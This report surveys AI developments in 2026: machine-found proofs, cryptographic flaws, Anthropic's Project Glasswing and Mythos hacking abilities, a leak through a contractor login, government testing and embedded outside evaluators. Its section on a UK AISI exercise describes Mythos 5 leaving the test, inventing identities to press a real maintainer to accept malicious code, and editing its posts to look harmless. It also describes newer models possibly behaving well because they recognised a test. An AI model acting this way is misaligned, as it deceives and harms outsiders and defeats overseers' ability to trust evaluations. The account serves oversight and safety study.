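Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, where some distances occur in many directions. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid makes that distance 1. Larger grids allow distances with even more directions, but the number of pairs at distance 1 still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

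An internal OpenAI model disproved this. It replaced the grid with points from more complicated number systems and showed that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May, after outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI had good reason to ask them for this check because it had recently been criticized for overstating GPT-5's role in solving other Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

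In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians describe their involvement. Sellke and Sawhney, by then both at OpenAI, asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory. Gowers heard about the result from Bubeck on a video call, but misunderstood and spent the evening thinking the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample, because he could more easily imagine a computer doing that without deep insight.

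The group also simplified the proof. The original gave no explicit value for δ, and the simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One member of the group, Will Sawin, showed that δ can be 0.014.

To assess what the model could do, Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The first hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample, which would help a lot because most experts believed Erdős's conjecture. He guessed that the whole set would be fairly short, and that AI might have an advantage on problems like this one without being close to overtaking mathematicians in general. But he also bet that models would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

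The mathematicians could do all of this without the model, but they could not tell from a single success how often it failed. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems but did not say in its announcement how many the model had failed to solve. OpenAI did publish the model's success rates on the unit distance problem itself.

The same doubt arose that summer, when OpenAI published proofs of ten results found by an unreleased version of Astra. OpenAI said each had cost less than $2,000, and Willison (2026) remarked that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) avoids this weakness because outside mathematicians had chosen ten research problems, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all of them and shared its attempts. Companies should more often test models on a full set of problems chosen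 by outsiders and share the attempts.

Sharing only results works well in mathematics because a proof contains the evidence for its conclusion. It would work badly in medicine, because a doctor who sees ten excellent diagnoses still doesn't know whether the model also made a hundred dangerous ones.

### What a proof checker can settle

Anthropic relied on its own staff and on software to check a result it posted on 2 December 2026. The result settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators. An operator is a rule that turns vectors into other vectors while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every operator has a vector that it only multiplies by a number, so it maps the line through that vector into itself.

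Infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces are used in quantum mechanics, and a bounded operator on such a space is one that cannot stretch vectors by an unlimited factor. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases of the zero vector and the whole space. A five-page paper signed by Claude proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

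Anthropic had used a similar process in August. Anthropic (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved at the time, and that two of the company's mathematicians validated the improved result. Anthropic also published a formal version of its proof and detailed transcripts of Claude's work.

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of logic from what came before. It does the line-by-line checking that Terence Tao had to do himself when GPT-4 produced plausible nonsense. Anyone with the formal file can run the check, so the company's interest in the result matters less. An accepted formal proof is stronger evidence of correctness than the approval of a few referees.

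Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Suppose the formal version of the invariant subspace problem had accidentally allowed real spaces of any dimension. A quarter turn of an ordinary plane would then be a counterexample, because it maps no line through the origin into itself. The checker would accept the proof, but the original problem would still be open. Experts can usually check the definitions and the final statement much faster than the whole proof.

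A checker also can't determine whether a result is new or important. It would have accepted the proof that GPT-5 gave Guruswami and Gopalan as readily as Alon's original. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, asked whether mathematicians had learned anything about geometry from the unit distance result, and answered with "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory was more useful here than they had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Mathematicians agreed long ago that an answer to a problem as famous as the invariant subspace problem would matter, but they haven't judged the importance of most results a model might prove.

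Credit can be even harder to settle. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. This solved one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours about the proof's origins that spread among mathematicians before the announcement. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned from his unpublished work with a colleague, Alpöge. He also raised the possibility that private material in OpenAI's Codex had contributed.

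OpenAI denied both suggestions. Mark Chen told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. A proof checker can't show where the idea came from, because it only checks whether the proof is valid. OpenAI's records might show this, but an outsider would need access to them.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Scientists with early access have a further worry, because OpenAI's tester agreement could require a mathematician to get the company's permission to publish a theorem. Before bringing their best ideas to an unreleased model, scientists should ask for a written right to publish their own work and a promise that the company's researchers will not read their sessions.

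### Weaknesses in cryptography

Unlike a proof about fluids, a flaw in the methods that protect bank payments and private messages could do damage if made public. In late July 2026, as Willison noted, Anthropic published some cryptographic weaknesses it had found with Mythos Preview after spending $100,000 on the model's output. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses that they reported to the US government but did not publish.

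The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, Digg, December 2026). On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

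There are serious reasons to pause. Replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, and until then every new finding is another secret that could leak. A small team is also easier to protect than a large research programme. But the agency has its own interests, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American systems, and an unpublished weakness can help it break those codes.

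*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for disclosing the findings carefully without slowing the research. Goldwasser thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The $100,000 cost of Anthropic's earlier work supports this, since many governments and criminal groups could afford that once they had a comparable model. A pause by two American companies would not stop them, and it would slow down the people best placed to find out which methods need replacing.

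Goldwasser's approach depends on who sees the findings. Cryptographers who design replacements need enough detail to avoid repeating the flaw, while most other people only need to know what to replace and when. For now, the public has to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat. If one of the attacks is practical, the companies could demonstrate it by decrypting messages that an outside cryptographer prepared, without revealing how the attack works. If the attacks are only theoretical, an independent expert would have to review them in confidence.

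## Early access for cyber defenders and governments

A description of a software flaw helps attackers as much as it helps the programmers who have to fix it. A developer whose model can find such flaws therefore has to decide who may use it first. Anthropic faced this decision in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It did not release the model generally, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Governments also wanted access, to protect their own systems and to find out how dangerous the new models were.

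### What Anthropic found in the model

The public first heard of Claude Mythos on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post exposed by a security lapse. The draft described the model as "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of early customers.

The official announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. Over the previous few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

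One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a video program that many others rely on, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Such tools mostly try huge numbers of inputs and check whether the program fails, so they can miss a flaw that appears only under an unusual combination of conditions. The model also turned an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine by combining several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers.

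Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general ability to program and reason. If that is right, any company that builds a model good enough at programming will also have built one that is good at hacking, even if it didn't intend to.

Anthropic's researchers worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits than about its ability to find flaws. An attacker needs both a flaw and an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. One flaw often gives an attacker only a limited power, such as reading off-limits memory, and modern software has several layers of defence. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into these limited powers and combine them into a complete attack. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes a case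 in which the model reportedly linked four flaws to break out of a web browser's protections and gain higher privileges on the computer. Anthropic said this would have taken security experts weeks.

An outside evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. It was still a serious tool for a skilled attacker.

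Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws in April because nobody had fixed them yet. For many, it instead published a cryptographic hash of its report, a short string that a computer calculates from the text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic had written the same text by April. Readers cannot judge whether the flaw was real until they see the details.

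*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but a company does gain prestige from a model that it calls too dangerous to sell. The best reply to Altman comes from the work of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. It is very unlikely to have made that many repairs just to help Anthropic's publicity.

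### Admission to Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven partners at the launch: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These organisations could use the model on their own programs and on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

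Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and it promised a public report within 90 days.

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) outlines how it chose them. A successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the European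 Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

OpenAI relied less on a closed list. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, checks the identity of security professionals and then lets them do work that its models' filters might otherwise block. This can bring in many more defenders than choosing organisations one by one. OpenAI also put GPT-6 Astra on general sale despite the model's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Once a model is on general sale, its filters have to stop unverified users from misusing it. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview because it did not trust any company's filters to do that.

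On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not built safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that had. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with what it called strong safeguards, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for invited users. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in between, but such a quick change makes it harder to tell how firm the original standard was.

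Anthropic has also opened more ways for defenders to apply. In August it announced $35 million of free use for open-source developers (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). Security professionals can apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three levels of access since 6 October. Project Glasswing members are moving into one of these levels. Taking applications is closer to OpenAI's approach than the original list of partners was.

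### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers did.

Anthropic had also used the model to examine more than 1,000 open-source projects. It gives unusually detailed figures for what happened to the flaws that the model rated as serious:

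| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

The people who checked the model's findings agreed that a flaw existed in about nine cases out of ten, but that it was serious in only about six out of ten. This is a good record for a program working mostly by itself. It also means that somebody has to check every finding, because maintainers cannot afford to treat thousands of reports as emergencies when four in ten are not serious. (The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked, because the maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its findings directly.)

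Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says that it was still early in the 90 days the industry normally allows before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably missed some fixes. Even so, several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor reports written by other AI models.

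Companies with paid staff fixed their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Volunteers who maintain programs in their spare time have no paid staff to help them, even though banks and hospitals may depend on those programs.

### How long the lead has to be

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a head start for defenders. The idea is that attackers will eventually get a model as capable as Mythos, but they won't be able to use any flaw that defenders have already fixed. The argument is sound if defenders have enough time to repair the flaws and install the repairs, and if attackers don't get the model or the list of unfixed flaws in the meantime.

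Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If the success rate so far held, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 suspected flaws in open-source software were real and serious. Maintainers had fixed about 75 in total by 22 May. They would need to fix that many every week to finish in a year, or about 150 a week to finish in six months.

Once a fix is written, users still have to install it. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so anyone who delays the update by a month may be in more danger than before the fix was published. A bank can usually update its servers within days, but a hospital may have to test an update carefully before installing it on medical equipment.

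Defenders' lead was probably shorter than Anthropic hoped. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level in September, five months after Glasswing launched, and OpenAI describes a model at that level in much the same terms Anthropic had used for Mythos Preview. The protections on GPT-6 Astra may still have kept its full abilities from most attackers. The lead now depends partly on how well such protections work, and defenders could lose it suddenly if someone finds a reliable way around them or a company releases a similar model without them.

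A short lead can still be worth having. Mozilla's 271 repairs protect Firefox users whatever happens next, and the 75 open-source fixes do the same for people who use that software. The strongest case for the programme is that it made some of the most important software safer, even if defenders gained no permanent advantage.

ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* warns that, because repairs are slow, the programme could create a huge collection of unfixed flaws that is worth stealing. By 22 May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone. Attackers who obtained this list would not need the model to find them. Anthropic could reduce the danger by searching only as fast as maintainers can make repairs, but an attacker might then find a flaw first.

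### A contractor's login

The second condition was in doubt from the start. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had started using Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents, and saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined that person's login with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was. The source said the group had avoided hacking tasks to escape notice, and that it could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

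Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It said nothing indicated that the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. VKTR noted that, as of late April, Anthropic had still not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group had lost access, or whether anyone had used the model in an attack.

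The demonstration makes it very likely that unauthorised people used the model. The claim about other unreleased models is weaker because it comes only from Bloomberg's source. No public evidence shows that the group did any damage or copied the model's weights. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described serious misuse since December 2025, and only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model. In that case, someone improperly used a model's answers to train another model. This is mildly reassuring, but the review covered only the most notable cases Anthropic had found, so it could not include any misuse Anthropic missed.

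David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That argument is persuasive. He also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had, but this is only a guess.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of members. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider gain access during a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. Anthropic had about 200 members after the June expansion, so it had to plan for a leak even if every member was careful.

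The risk also depends on the kind of leak. The forum's members apparently used the model on servers where somebody could cut off their access. That would have been impossible if they had copied the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A developer can therefore give many defenders access at a tolerable risk if it watches for unusual use and can withdraw access quickly. In this case, the developer seems to have learned of the intruders about two weeks late, possibly from a journalist.

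### Choosing who is protected first

In April, an organisation outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview, no matter how good its security was or how much it was willing to pay. Tech Jacks Solutions pointed this out at the time and asked whether Anthropic would publish its membership criteria. Anthropic's later explanation about attacks that could affect 100 million people is helpful, but it describes the members rather than setting a rule that a rejected applicant could appeal to.

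The eleven named partners were all American, and most were very large. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic had good reason to start with large companies, because the partners' software runs on billions of devices and one repair at Microsoft or Apple protects far more people than one at a regional bank. But Microsoft will not repair a regional bank's own software, and Lindner expected smaller companies to have the most trouble keeping up with attackers who use AI.

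Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By June it had admitted about 200. No developer could vet hundreds of thousands of applicants in a few weeks, so Anthropic had to leave out almost everyone at first. This was unfair less because so few were admitted than because one company decided in private which hospitals and power suppliers got access first.

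In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be better placed to do this work. Such a body would be a clear improvement if it published the criteria, heard appeals and reserved some places for organisations that are important to a small country or region. But it would probably be slower than a company, and a head start of a few months leaves little time for deliberation. A developer could admit the obvious candidates immediately and let the independent body choose the rest.

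### What governments can test, and what they can stop

Governments used Mythos Preview both to defend their systems and to evaluate the model. By late April, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reportedly had access, and the Treasury wanted it. In June a US official disclosed that the model had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). This test is a strong argument for giving governments early access, since no outside company could have searched those systems.

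The main arrangements for testing models are voluntary:

| Arrangement | What is tested | When | Who does the testing | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with five developers, reported in May 2026 | Risks to national security, including hacking | Before release | CAISI | None |
| US framework finalised in August 2026 | Advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get the model | Federal agencies, using a test developed by the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA | None; the developer chooses whether to take part |
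| British testing | Hacking and other dangerous abilities, safeguards, alignment | Usually before release | AISI | None |

The US framework came from the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. He had delayed it in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the agencies first had to develop a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold for it. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may then offer the government early access. The director of the NSA plays a leading role in deciding which models are covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

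The administration met its deadline of 1 August but did not publish the result. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration had not named the models likely to be covered or said when testing would begin. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because they could reveal what American spies know about other countries' systems and a developer could train its model on them. But it could safely publish who runs the tests, how long they take and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies treat competing companies alike.

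If the government uses the full 30 days before anyone else gets the model, software companies lose a month of a lead that may last only five or six months. The agencies could avoid this by letting defenders start work on the most important software while the government's tests continue.

Britain's institute has more testing experience and publishes more of its findings, but it depends just as much on developers' cooperation. On 9 September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model without sending it to the institute, the first time it had done so. The institute had no power to object, which shows how easily a developer can skip a voluntary test. Anthropic still cooperated afterwards, and the institute tested a prerelease version of Mythos 5.2.

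### The order to suspend Fable 5

A government can also act outside these arrangements. On 12 June, ten days after signing the order that called for voluntary testing, the Trump administration sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, according to Burns's *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5*.

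The government's letter gave no details of its concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the technique it had seen was narrow and had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, testers including the US government and AISI had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

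Only Anthropic's side of this dispute is public, and the company had a strong commercial reason to call the problem small. The government may have known something it could not put in a letter. Still, it doesn't serve anyone well when officials help test a model for weeks, raise no public objection, and then have it withdrawn three days after launch. The agencies should have been able to delay the release if they had a serious concern, and without one, customers should not have lost the model overnight.

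The episode also makes it harder to call American testing purely voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the June order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications, and a developer that saw Fable 5 taken off sale has an obvious reason to cooperate. Anthropic said it believed the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would give test results a clear effect and developers a way to challenge them. By August, Fable 5 was generally available again.

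### When a government test reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking exercise that showed how testing can itself cause harm. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in them and ran the exercise 122 times. As was common practice at the time, it gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

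In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

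The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. The model's unauthorised activity had started on 25 July, three days before AISI noticed the unusual traffic and stopped the runs. AISI's security team found it through general monitoring of the institute's network, because nobody had set up a way to monitor the exercise in real time. AISI admits that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

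Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). This rate is weak evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The runs were also not fully independent, because one copy of the model left public messages and accounts that later copies found and used. However, the model also went beyond the intended task in some runs where it had everything it needed to succeed within the rules.

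The models' instructions did not tell them to deceive anyone, but they also did not forbid deception or restrict internet use to downloads. AISI explained that such restrictions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Human security testers normally get a written list of permitted targets, and it seems sensible to give models one too. But instructions alone would not have been enough. When AISI simulated the situation, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not make it attack less often, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

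Anthropic published its own investigation on the same day in October. It called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026), a franker judgement than one might expect from a company about its own product. Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out AISI's investigation, found the problem particularly prominent in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in other developers' models.

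Newer Claude models attacked less often in the repeated exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two investigations differ on why. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have behaved well because they recognised a test; they mentioned being tested more often than older models did. The repeated exercise can't show which explanation is right, because it really was a simulation. A model that said so was correct, and its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat a real maintainer.

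AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access, limits what the model can reach, and is adding monitors that can block actions during a test. It now also checks that a task can be solved in the intended way. By August it had searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

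Limiting what a model can reach is probably the most useful of these changes. The models needed the internet only to download tools. AISI could have put copies of the tools on its own servers, or allowed connections only to a short list of sites where the model could not post anything. Either measure would have prevented the attack on the open-source project, regardless of how the model reasoned about it. But the test would be less realistic, since human attackers use the open internet, and it may underestimate how much a model could help them.

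Outside testing still has value despite the incident. AISI learned something important about Mythos 5 that Anthropic's own tests had not made clear, and it published an account within a week. But a model working for days without its filters and with an open internet connection is more dangerous than the product sold to customers. Besides the controls on people in RUSI's matrix, a developer that shares an unrestricted version should ask the evaluator to show that the model cannot reach anyone outside the test and that someone will be monitoring for attempts.

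## Outside evaluators placed inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with access close to an employee's. Until then, even well-known evaluators often got only a week or two with a model before its launch. Other companies soon made similar promises, and a group of evaluators published the conditions they thought the work required. Since then, people have mainly argued over whether an evaluator can be independent of a company that chose it, supervises its access and in some cases pays it.

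### Amodei's commitment

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He added that other companies, including his own, had had similar but milder incidents.

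Embedded evaluators are the first of Amodei's three steps, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination among governments, including authoritarian ones. The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models. Amodei wanted them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. He considers this the step that makes any promise to slow down verifiable, which matters because a company that slows down will want to know that its rivals have too. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

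Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would also have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. The announcement came at the end of a bad week for Anthropic, in which Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic therefore had a reputation to repair, but these terms are specific enough that outsiders can at least check whether it keeps them.

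Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison makes his plan sound stronger than it is. A bank supervisor works for a public authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave. An embedded evaluator can find a problem and tell people about it, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

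### What the other companies offered

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Altman gave the most detail, saying on the day Amodei's essay appeared that OpenAI would give independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and let them publish what they found. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in support of embedding outside evaluators.

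Ten days later OpenAI announced its plan to let outside groups assess models during training. It was talking to METR and Redwood Research, which had both investigated the Hugging Face attack. But it said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work, as it had done before. Constantin pointed out that this was vaguer than Altman's promise.

OpenAI published a more detailed document on the same day, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the document covers four areas of assessment and seven principles. Much of it depends on the *safety case*, a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. A safety case has to state its assumptions and any remaining risk, and each claim in it should be specific enough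 to test against evidence.

The first area is the safety cases, from training through release. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide the work by expertise. They would check whether the evidence supports the claims, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether the training methods reward deception. The last question is a good one for outsiders, but an evaluator who gets a finished model a week before launch has almost no chance of answering it.

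Assessors would also test safeguards. They would have "grey box" access, which normally means knowing part of how a system works, and would try to break the protections against misuse in hacking and biology. OpenAI also wants them to test how its agents interact with sandboxes and access controls under realistic conditions.

Under the principles, a developer gets time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it, and may request redactions. The delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, because publishing it early would help people misuse the model. It is harder to justify when the finding is that staff ignored a condition in a safety case, because publishing that puts only the company's reputation at risk.

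### The evaluators' five conditions

On 18 September more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist Stuart Russell and many people who run or work for evaluation organisations. This last group would benefit if companies hired more evaluators, but would lose business under some of the conditions.

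The table compares the five conditions with what Anthropic had arranged by early December and what OpenAI had offered in September:

| Condition in the letter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence.** AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control. | METR takes no payment for evaluations. Accenture, another evaluator, is a major customer of Anthropic. | Independence is a stated priority, but OpenAI had named no partner. |
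| **Several viewpoints.** Companies embed more than one organisation and let them report where they disagree with each other or with staff. | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with early talks under way with Hugging Face | Several assessors, each reviewing a different part |
| **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company may redact only for a few listed reasons, within a time limit. | No veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did. | Time to fix problems before publication, and a right to request redactions |
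| **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators are safe from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding after an unwelcome finding. | METR lives on donations. Accenture has a commercial relationship to lose. | No terms set |
| **Privileged access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as senior staff who do comparable work. | The same access as its risk-assessment teams | Desks, badges and laptops in Altman's version; possible office visits in the later one |

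Anthropic's offer is strongest on access. The letter excludes only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and Anthropic promises nearly the same access.

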